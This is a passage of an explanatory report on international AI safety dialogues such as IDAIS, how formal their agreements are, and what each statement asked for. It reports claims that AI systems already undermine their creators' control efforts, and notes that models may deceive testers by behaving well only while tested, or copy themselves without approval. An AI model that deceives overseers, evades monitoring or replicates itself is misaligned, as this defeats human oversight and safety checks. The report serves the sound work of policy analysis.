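# International scientific dialogue on AI safety and its relation to formal agreements

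## What is a scientific dialogue, and what makes an agreement formal?

A scientific dialogue on AI safety is a meeting at which scientists from several countries compare evidence about the risks of advanced AI and, often, publish a joint text. One prominent series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has brought together senior researchers from China, the West and elsewhere since 2023. Its fifth meeting was at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The participants included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award in computing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), they drafted and signed a statement at the meeting on cyberattacks and biological misuse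 that AI makes easier.

They signed in their own names, and no state took on any duty as a result. The signatories clearly saw the limits of promises without legal force, since they recommended, among other things, that governments and developers set thresholds for testing AI systems "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Turning that recommendation into a binding agreement would take a good deal of further procedure.

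Four terms recur in such texts. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. A red line is a specified AI behaviour, capability or use that proponents of the line want every country to prohibit. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples from an IDAIS statement, autonomous replication and the deception of regulators. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Experts are still working on what these terms mean across languages. More than 30 Chinese and American participants spent part of a November 2025 meeting in Dubai on the terminology of "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence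 and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

### The three tracks

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. In Track I, officials speak for their governments. In Track 1.5, officials take part informally, alongside private experts. In Track II, only private experts take part. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track II" in 1981. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) notes in its guide that neither Track 1.5 nor Track II carries the official weight of a meeting between governments. Talks can move from one track to another. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, a primer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the example of the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which grew out of unofficial discussions that governments later took over.

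The United States and China held their first Track I talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A foreign ministry director-general co-chaired for China, and officials from the State Department and the National Security Council co-chaired for the United States, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The talks were official but unproductive, and Ryan Hass, a former US official, calls them "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. In September 2026 the governments agreed to a standing dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include an "incident line" for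 AI safety emergencies.

One example of a Track 1.5 dialogue is the China-US meeting that the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, held in Beijing on 25 August 2026. About 40 people attended, and AI was one of several topics. The mix of officials and non-officials at a Track 1.5 meeting can differ between the two sides. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, mentions officials from both countries, but the officials it describes came from Chinese departments and local governments, and the Americans came from "strategic and business circles".

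The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part, told Brookings that it is valuable partly because it gives governments "total deniability", since they can take up an idea or decline it. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that American and Chinese experts also held unofficial talks in Thailand in the same month as the official Geneva meeting.

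IDAIS is also a Track II dialogue, but an unusual one, because its participants set out to reach a public consensus. Samm Sacks, a scholar of Chinese technology policy who joined several Track II talks in the summer of 2026, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public. IDAIS participants presumably lose some of that candour, but they produce a text that outsiders can read, quote and criticise.

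### Five degrees of formality

Joint texts differ in who has agreed to them and in what a party risks by ignoring them.

| Text | Who consents | What follows from a breach | How the text can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert statement | The signatories, each for themselves | Nothing in law; perhaps a loss of standing among colleagues | The group writes a new one |
| Mandated assessment | Governments consent to the mandate; the experts answer for the findings | There is no promise to break; a government may ignore the findings | A new edition replaces the old |
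| Political declaration | Governments, through leaders or ministers | Criticism and lost trust, but no legal claim | A later summit adopts new words, or a government drops its support |
| Technical arrangement between agencies | The agencies, within powers they already hold | The partner agency stops sharing or testing | The agencies agree new terms between themselves |
| Treaty | States, usually by signature and then ratification | Legal responsibility; other parties may claim redress or, after a serious breach, suspend the treaty | The parties amend it under its own rules, and an amendment normally binds only those that accept it |

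A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is a formal agreement. In October 2025, former officials and experts from the United States and China met in Beijing for a Track II dialogue on the digital economy and issued the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Despite its name, it is an expert statement with recommendations. Conversely, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a written agreement between states that international law governs is a treaty "whatever its particular designation".

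A scientific dialogue does not produce a formal agreement just because a government hosts it. Singapore organised scientific exchanges on AI safety in April 2025 and May 2026, and the second led to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). That text sets out research priorities but does not commit other governments to fund them.

A mandated assessment has closer ties to governments, though not as close as the word "mandate" suggests. The countries at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the series that includes *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). For that edition, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the independent experts kept full discretion over the content, so nominating a panellist did not mean endorsing the findings.

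Governments themselves make political declarations, but no law obliges them to join the next one. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration. China stayed out of the intergovernmental statement at the 2024 Seoul summit, as Siddiqui and colleagues note, and the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration in Paris in February 2025, according to Euronews (2025).

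Arrangements between agencies attract less attention. Several countries have AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the British and American institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such work can yield more usable information than a declaration with many more signatures, so more formal agreements do not always have more practical effect.

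In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI that deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Scholefield and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. A framework convention is a treaty that sets broad obligations and leaves the detail to later agreements, called protocols. The UN climate convention has this form, which suits fields where states agree that a problem exists well before they agree on specific numbers.

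### The stages of a treaty

A treaty begins when a government persuades others that a problem deserves a negotiation, and together they agree on an agenda for the talks. Negotiators then bargain over the text and adopt it, after which states sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join, but it does not yet have to carry out the terms.

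Ratification is a state's decision to be bound by a treaty. In the United States, the president may ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present consent. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify. Even a ratified treaty may not bind any state until it meets the conditions for entry into force set out in its text, commonly a minimum number of ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first.

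After a treaty enters into force, the parties meet to review how it is working. This last stage would matter a great deal for AI. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues survey would regulate AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation, and better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a given capability. One draft treaty would have the parties meet at least once a year to reconsider the threshold. Other researchers want such thresholds revised as often as every couple of months. No legislature ratifies amendments that quickly, so the parties would have to agree at the outset that a smaller body may change the threshold for all of them. Some governments will dislike committing to a number they do not yet know.

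A binding agreement places legal obligations on a state, and enforcement is what happens if the state fails to meet them. International law has no general police force, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In practice, the other parties do most of the enforcing by withdrawing benefits or restricting trade, and they need to verify a breach before they can do this fairly.

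Enforcement can also exist without a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for an international organisation that would certify states against AI safety standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A country that stayed outside could therefore lose a market without breaking any legal promise.

### One prohibition, written three ways

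One example is the rule that no AI system should copy itself without human approval. The three versions here are illustrations, and no group of scientists, summit or treaty conference has adopted them.

A scientists' statement might read, "No AI system should copy itself without human approval. We, the undersigned, call on developers and governments to make sure that none does."

> **Illustrative summit declaration**
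> We, the governments at this summit, share the view that no AI system should copy itself without human approval. Each of us intends to work with developers in our own country to prevent this, in line with our own laws, and we will review progress at our next summit.

> *Illustrative treaty article*
>
> 1. Each Party shall prohibit any person under its jurisdiction from allowing a covered system to copy itself without human approval, and shall provide penalties in its domestic law.
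> 2. "Covered system" means an AI system whose training used more than X operations. "Copy itself" means to place its own weights on another computer, or to start another instance of itself, by its own action. "Human approval" means a prior, recorded decision by a person the operator has authorised, stating how many copies the system may make and where.
> 3. Paragraph 1 does not apply to tests on isolated computers under a licence from a national authority.
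> 4. Each Party shall report violations to the other Parties within Y days and shall accept the inspections described in Annex A.
> 5. The Conference of the Parties shall review the value of X every year and may change it by a two-thirds vote.

The scientists need only a sentence and their names, and they can leave "copy" undefined because nobody will have to decide a case under it. In the summit version, governments speak, state an intention and set a date for follow-up. The phrase "in line with our own laws" also gives them a way out, which allows governments with very different laws to sign the same text.

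Much of the treaty article's extra length comes from a change in who has to act. A scientist can write that an AI system should not do something, but a treaty binds states, and each state must then turn the duty into law for the companies and laboratories on its territory. The definitions also have to settle awkward cases, because penalties depend on the wording. For example, ordinary cloud software copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) whenever demand for a service rises, and the words "by its own action" keep that copying outside the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers an AI agent with general permission to launch helpers. The article makes an exception for tests because researchers who want to know whether a model can replicate have to let it try.

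Setting the value of X would take a negotiation of its own. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues collect put the threshold for oversight anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousand-fold range, although the people who made them broadly agree on the aim. The article still lacks its annex on inspections and a clause on entry into force.

### Why cooperate across borders, and where

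Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons why researchers want international agreements as well as domestic regulation. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require help from several countries. Harm from AI also crosses borders. When a developer publishes a model's weights in one country, people around the world soon have copies, and nobody can recall them. Finally, a state that expects its rivals to neglect safety is under pressure to neglect it too. Not everyone concludes that a treaty is necessary. Bessent has put the responsibility on the companies, which he says "can slow down anytime they want to". Countries can act on that view quickly through national liability rules, but these are hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no business in the country. Other researchers accept the case for cooperation but doubt that states can ratify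 anything soon, given their rivalry and their different approaches to regulation. They would rather build on voluntary standards and existing institutions.

There are many international forums for discussing AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) describes two meetings held within roughly six weeks in the summer of 2026. AI executives joined G7 leaders in France, and the UN convened its 193 member states in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, informed by the first report from its new scientific panel. The US-China dialogue was due to advance in Shenzhen that November, where Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

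| Forum | Dates | Who convenes | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | About 2019 onwards | Brookings and Tsinghua University | Former officials and private experts | Private exchanges and policy ideas |
| IDAIS | October 2023 onwards; fifth meeting April 2026 | Safe AI Forum and partner institutions | Senior Chinese, Western and other scientists; governance experts | Signed consensus statements |
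| China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue | 2023 onwards; third meeting August 2026 | Chinese Communist Party's International Department and Asia Society | Officials, scholars, business figures | Informal exchanges and proposals |
| AI summits | Bletchley 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025 | Host governments | Governments, companies, researchers | Political declarations and company pledges |
| International AI Safety Report | January 2025; February 2026 | Mandate from the Bletchley countries | Over 100 experts in 2026, with a nominated advisory panel | Scientific assessment |
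| International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety | April 2025; May 2026 | Singapore | AI safety researchers | Singapore Consensus on research priorities |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | First report 2026 | United Nations | Independent experts | Scientific assessment |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First session summer 2026 | United Nations | 193 member states | Intergovernmental discussion |
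| US-China AI dialogue | Agreed September 2026 | The two governments | Senior officials | Planned incident channel and talks on protocols |

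## What have the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked for?

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety signed five consensus statements between October 2023 and April 2026. Nearly all of the requests in them are addressed to governments or AI developers, and many call for legally binding rules. The first four statements discuss at length the danger that AI systems will escape human control. In the fifth, the signatories turned to the danger of people using AI to attack others.

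### From invitation to briefing

Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang convened the first meeting. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, organised it with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts policy discussions. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the meeting aimed to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments, and prepare for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

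The first meeting almost certainly took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. CHAI, a partner in the event, names that venue in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places the meeting at Bletchley Park, possibly because the British government held its own AI summit there days after the scientists published their text.

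The Safe AI Forum has run the series since the second meeting. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded the Forum, which began as a project of FAR.AI. It finds partners for each meeting: the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) in Beijing, the Berggruen Institute in Venice, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in Shanghai, and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative in London. The Forum says it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, but this doesn't identify its donors.

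The organisers' accounts mention no open call for participants or nominations by outside bodies, so the conveners and hosts presumably decide whom to invite. They invite specialists in law, diplomacy and governance as well as computer scientists. Contact continues between meetings. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI a month before the London dialogue for discussions with Yao and others.

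The participants agree on a text, then present it to people with influence. In Beijing they spent the first day discussing safety research and possible regulation, and finished the day with a statement. The speed suggests that somebody had prepared a draft. On the second day they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the meeting. FAR.AI was describing its own guests, and its account includes no commitment by any official.

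In Venice the scientists presented their text to a group that included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang said at the time that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements in forming policy, though only evidence from those governments could confirm this.

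### Oxford, October 2023: registration and shutdown

The signatories of the first statement warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, that future systems might escape human control, and that even systems that did what their makers wanted could weaken existing institutions. In the English version, they concluded that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version uses 将 ("will") instead of "may".

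Most of the dialogues' recommendations concern domestic regulation. Participants asked governments to require anyone creating, selling or using a model above a certain capability threshold to register it, and to apply the same rule to copies and derivatives of open-source models. They also asked governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. Developers would give the authorities their risk assessments and their predictions of how their systems would behave. A regulator could learn a lot from the predictions, because a developer that often wrongly predicts its own system's behaviour probably doesn't understand the system well enough to vouch for it.

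The signatories also asked for "clear red lines". If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. Developers would have to satisfy regulators, both while training the most advanced models and before releasing them, that their systems would not cross the lines. The statement does not specify the lines. It also asks governments to preserve the ability to shut down all copies, which would be hard to do for models whose weights anyone can download.

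The group's last request was that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that government agencies fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. At the international level, it asked only for a "coordination process" and did not propose an institution to run it.

### Beijing, March 2024: five red lines

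Five months later the group drew the lines. They called the list non-exhaustive and said that later dialogues would add to it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains these five:

1. Autonomous replication or improvement: an AI system should need "explicit human approval and assistance" to copy or improve itself. The line covers exact copies and also the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability.
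2. Power seeking: an AI system should not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
3. Assisting weapon development: an AI system should not "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. Cyberattacks: an AI system should not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
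5. Deception: an AI system should not be able to mislead its designers or regulators "consistently" about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit an ability, so a model that could copy itself would be in breach even if it had never tried. The line on power seeking prohibits actions instead. The line on weapons mainly concerns how much a system helps a human user, which researchers can measure only by comparing people who have the system with people who don't.

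The replication line requires an operator's assistance as well as approval, so a model that copied itself unaided would break the rule even if its operator had agreed. The deception line is narrower than its title suggests. It covers only false impressions given to designers or regulators about the other four dangers, so a chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund doesn't cross it. Its purpose is to keep safety tests meaningful, since no one could check the other lines if a system could reliably fool its testers.

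The signatories added a plan for enforcing the lines. Governments would immediately start registering models and training runs above set thresholds of computation or capability. National regulators would adopt requirements that matched a global standard, and an international audit would determine whether a country's rules met it. Access to global markets would depend on the result, a much stronger demand than the Oxford request for coordination. Developers would bear the burden of proof, which they could meet with rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The group also called for multilateral agreements with enforcement mechanisms, and repeated the request that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

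### Venice, September 2024: who would check, and how

The Beijing signatories left others to work out how a regulator would know that a system was approaching a red line, and the Venice meeting focused on that question. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is the most detailed of the first three texts, and its proposals fall under three headings.

Under the emergency preparedness agreements, each state would first set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its own territory. An international body would then bring these authorities together and ensure that each state adopted a minimum set of measures: registration of models, disclosure by developers, and "tripwires", which are pre-agreed warning signs that trigger a response. The authorities would also write a global contingency plan for severe incidents. States would do all this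 regardless of how soon they expected advanced AI to arrive, so governments with very different forecasts could join the same agreement.

The safety assurance framework would apply to developers. States would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. Limited testing would be enough for a model below the threshold, but a developer would have to submit a safety case before releasing a model above it. In aviation and nuclear power, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to operate in stated conditions. The Venice signatories wanted a quantitative version that would convince the scientific community. Independent auditors would check the safety case, with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. A state could also require outside experts to approve it before the developer trained the model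 further.

Checks would continue after release, because AI systems that interact with users and with one another may behave in ways no laboratory test predicts. Automatic monitors could confirm that the safety case's assumptions still held, and shut a model down if someone ran it in conditions the case did not cover. The signatories also suggested that engineers should have a personal duty to the public, like that of doctors and lawyers.

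Verification research, the third heading, would develop ways to check such claims without exposing secrets. If a company declares that a training run stayed below a threshold, for example, an inspector needs to confirm this without seeing the company's code or data, and a foreign inspector will face even more suspicion. The group proposed starting with claims developers make to their own governments and later extending the methods to claims states make to each other. They named audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips as possible tools, and asked for a series of global funds to pay for the research. They pointed out that trusted verification had allowed states to commit to specific agreements despite geopolitical tension, and hoped it could do so again.

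A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to pay for it. The Oxford statement called AI safety a global public good eleven months before Venice, though Gardels describes Venice as the first consensus among leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. Venice added the mechanisms and an appeal to states to cooperate on safety, separately from their competition over AI capabilities.

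### Shanghai, July 2025: evidence that models deceive

The fourth meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025 in Shanghai, just before the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main annual AI event. Signatories at earlier meetings had mostly described loss of control as a future danger, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave several examples and case studies.

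A model has a capability if it can do something under suitable conditions, perhaps only when instructed, and a propensity if it tends to do it without instruction, which is more worrying. Case studies can establish that a model has undermined its controls at least once, but they are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because researchers usually design such experiments to bring out the behaviour. The signatories were more cautious about the larger danger, writing of "increasing evidence" that advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control", as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* quotes them. Concordia, an AI safety organisation whose chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement, saw the shift from future to present risk as a sign of greater urgency.

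Deception undermines the Venice plan in particular, because a safety case rests on tests and a model that detects a test can behave well until it ends. The Shanghai signatories responded by asking for evaluation before release and monitoring after it, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They also wanted research into systems that are safe by design, so that safety doesn't depend on controls developers add at the end.

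The dialogues' most ambitious request was for global, verifiable red lines. These would define actions that AI systems must never take, and an international body would coordinate standards and verification. Concordia describes the lines as behavioural, so they differ somewhat from those on the Beijing list, where three of the five prohibit an ability. An outsider can look for a prohibited action in logs or incident reports, but finding an ability requires a test that brings it out, and a deceptive model may hide it. However, under a ban on actions, proof of a breach may arrive after the harm.

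The scientists afterwards presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. A better-known meeting took place the same week, but its connection to IDAIS is less clear. On 24 July, the Shanghai party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on China's Politburo, met Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in Physics. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes the guests as experts attending the conference and does not mention IDAIS. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology during the conference. Concordia thinks he probably raised loss of control, but notes that neither meeting's official account specifies which safety risks came up.

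### London, April 2026: attackers with AI

In London the participants focused on a nearer danger, cyberattacks aided by AI. They wrote that AI is lowering the skill an attacker needs and raising the harm one attacker can do. In their statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in Chinese and English, they warned that within a year non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would be able to use "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities". Their reason was that frontier systems can complete in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They thought some damage was now likely, but that urgent action could keep it from becoming society-wide.

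The forecast's deadline is April 2027, but its accuracy will be difficult to judge because "certain" capabilities could mean one technique or many, and the signatories did not define "minimal capacity". On a generous reading, a single crime by one unskilled person might confirm the prediction.

The signatories expected the same pattern to develop more slowly in biology. They wrote that within two years frontier models had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. By mid-2025 models could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. The signatories did not claim that a novice could already carry out a whole biological attack with AI's help, and a model that answers questions well may still be poor at guiding someone through laboratory work.

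On cybersecurity, the group asked governments to urgently protect hospitals, power grids and similar systems, and to share signs of attacks across borders. It said leading AI countries should develop their own capacity to test models for attack capabilities. Developers should let trusted defenders use a powerful model first, so that they can repair the flaws it finds, and should check the identity of users of the most dangerous models. To prevent biological misuse, the group asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and for tiered oversight similar to the safety levels of biological laboratories. It also suggested removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of models with published weights. The group admitted that this would not be a lasting solution on its own, but said it could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

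The "legal compact" they wanted concerns thresholds of cyber capability. A model that reached one would have to be tested, and perhaps delayed, before release, which they thought particularly important for models with published weights. They did not say what kind of law they had in mind. Since the sentence names governments and developers as setting the thresholds, the compact could be a statute or a set of contracts in each country, but it could equally be an agreement between states that each carries out at home. The Chinese version, 法律契约 ("legal contract" or "legal compact"), is just as ambiguous. Their clearest request to states is to recognise a common threat and commit to preventing it, with a particular responsibility for the United States and China.

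The London recommendations are easier for rival governments to accept than the Beijing list, partly because they threaten those governments less. The Beijing line on cyberattacks covered any AI system, whoever operated it. The London recommendations are about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, and none asks a state to limit its own use of AI in cyberattacks. The London statement does not use the term "red line", but the systems it describes seem close to the fourth Beijing line. The signatories did not say whether any system had crossed it.

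### How the requests changed

The last column of the table describes the kind of commitment the signatories wanted from others.

| Statement | Risk named | Action asked | Addressee | Degree of formality requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Misuse; loss of control; weakened institutions | Registration, audits, red lines with immediate shutdown, one-third of R&D on safety | Governments, developers | Domestic regulation; an international coordination process |
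| Beijing, 2024 | Catastrophe from misuse or loss of control | Five red lines, international audits, market access tied to compliance, one-third of R&D on safety | Governments, developers, funders | Domestic rules to a global standard; multilateral agreements with enforcement |
| Venice, 2024 | Catastrophe that could arrive at any time | Emergency plans, safety cases, verification research | Mainly states; also developers and philanthropists | Agreements through an international body; later a global governance regime |
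| Shanghai, 2025 | Deception and loss of control | Safety assurance, verifiable red lines, safe-by-design research | Developers, the international community | Mandatory assurance; global red lines with an international body |
| London, 2026 | Cyber and biological misuse by non-state actors | Protection of infrastructure, testing, delayed release, access controls, DNA screening | States, developers, infrastructure operators | Commitment by states to prevention; a legal compact for cyber thresholds |

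The group called for tests and outside checks on developers from the first meeting to the last. In Oxford and Beijing it asked for a third of research spending to go to safety. In Venice this became a "significant fraction", and in London the group asked governments to fund safety research but gave no figure. Its proposals for international institutions were most elaborate in Venice, while in London it emphasized what each country should build at home and what it should share with others. The participants may have lowered their hopes for global rules, or thought that institutions would come too late for a danger they expected within a year.

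### Whose consensus is it?

IDAIS publishes the names of signatories, and 58 different people appear on the lists for the first four meetings. The counts and affiliations below come from those lists. The last column covers only companies, so it leaves out BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, two research institutes that also develop large models and have people among the signatories.

| Meeting | Signatories | Had signed an earlier statement | Companies developing large AI models with staff or advisers among the signatories |
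|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 19 | – | None |
| Beijing | 24 | 11 | Zhipu AI, ByteDance |
| Venice | 31 | 16 | Zhipu AI, Anthropic |
| Shanghai | 32 | 21 | Anthropic, StepFun, xAI |

Zhang is missing from the Venice list of signatories, although the organisers mark him elsewhere as having signed. Counting him would add one to both Venice figures. Yao, Bengio and Russell signed all five statements, including London's. Hinton first signed in Beijing and signed again in Venice and Shanghai.

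Two-thirds of the signatories in Shanghai were returning, so the fourth consensus partly reflects continued agreement among the same people. The conveners had already spoken publicly about the dangers of AI, and people who accept an invitation to discuss extreme risks are likely to take them seriously. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton but rejects their fears of human extinction, signed none of the four statements. The signatories' listed affiliations are mostly in China, the West and Singapore, with none in Africa, India or Latin America.

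A statement signed by both Yao and Bengio shows that eminent scientists in China and the West can endorse the same specific proposals, even if most of their colleagues disagree. Chinese participation has also been substantial. Four of the 19 signatories in Oxford worked for Chinese institutions, and 13 of the 24 in Beijing worked for Chinese institutions or companies. But the signatories were a selected group and IDAIS wasn't designed as an opinion poll, so its statements can't be cited as the view of AI scientists in general.

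Some of the signatories also have interests at stake. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, was an adviser to xAI and Scale AI. Despite these ties, Gardels, who co-founded the Berggruen Institute, a co-host of the Venice meeting, calls the scientists "disinterested". No signatory is listed as working for OpenAI or Google, or for DeepSeek or Alibaba in China.

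Some signatories have ties to states. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Two Shanghai signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that Concordia describes as important in AI testing, standards and policy advice. The Venice signatories included Ong Chen Hui, an executive at Singapore's information and media regulator, and Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of Singapore's AI safety institute. Because serving officials signed the Venice statement, that meeting looks closer to Track 1.5 than to a purely private exchange.

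These people did not commit their employers, and their employers may not have agreed with them. But their ties to those employers also give the dialogue much of its practical value. A company's head of research knows what its engineers could comply with, and someone who advises a ministry can take an idea back to it. Their interests are also mixed. Registration and a large safety budget would cost developers money, so an employee who endorses them is speaking against the employer's short-term interest, though established companies might gain if the rules kept smaller rivals out.

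Safety researchers also have an interest in the recommendations, though it attracts less notice. If developers and governments spent a third of their AI research budgets on safety, much of the money would go to the signatories' own field. Organisers sign the statements too. Six of the 31 signatories in Venice were Safe AI Forum staff, the head of FAR.AI or the president of the host institute. One of the six, Saad Siddiqui, also led the study of topics for US-China dialogues. These interests don't make the recommendations wrong, but they are a reason to look for support from people who neither organise the meetings nor stand to gain from the spending.

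It is harder to tell how far the signatories agreed with one another. The statements list their names but not their reservations, and words such as "unduly" and "substantially" let people with different limits in mind support the same sentence. In his comments on the Oxford meeting, Russell said that developers who could not show their approach was safe "cannot build or deploy their systems", while Zhang stressed investment in safety research. Both positions fit the Oxford text, but they would lead to very different laws.

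Gardels printed a version of the Venice statement in which the research funds were to reach a third of AI research and development, but the official text has "a significant fraction". He may have worked from a late draft, in which case someone chose to avoid the figure that the group had endorsed in Beijing six months earlier. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory helped to host. He is not listed among the signatories, possibly for an ordinary reason, although two of the laboratory's research scientists signed.

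The English and Chinese versions of the London statement define non-state actors differently. In English, they are "individuals, criminal groups, and other non-governmental entities" with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. In Chinese, they are actors without government authorisation. A private hacking group that works for a government with its approval fits the English definition but not a literal reading of the Chinese one. Attacks of that kind are a long-standing source of dispute between Washington and Beijing. The English text closes by putting the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the Chinese text puts them at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Hasty translation may explain all these differences, but treaty negotiators would have to settle which definition they meant.

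More testing would not remove every disagreement, because some are political. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua's security studies centre, Dong says that scientists can decide which capabilities need testing and what evidence a developer should supply. But she thinks it is naive to expect verification to make the technology apolitical, and she counts where to set red lines among the questions that remain political. A signature on an IDAIS statement is therefore good evidence that a scientist considers a danger serious and a type of remedy sensible, but weak evidence of where that scientist would set the limit, and even weaker evidence of where the scientist's government would set it.

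## Can scientists from rival countries do safety research together?

Scientists from rival countries already do some AI safety research together. American and Chinese researchers co-write papers, and people from both countries have helped to draft a shared research agenda in Singapore. However, China does not belong to the network in which government AI safety institutes run joint tests. The IDAIS signatories wanted far more money for safety research. How much of that money rivals could sensibly spend together depends on what the work would reveal and who would gain from it.

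### Why a competitor would share a result

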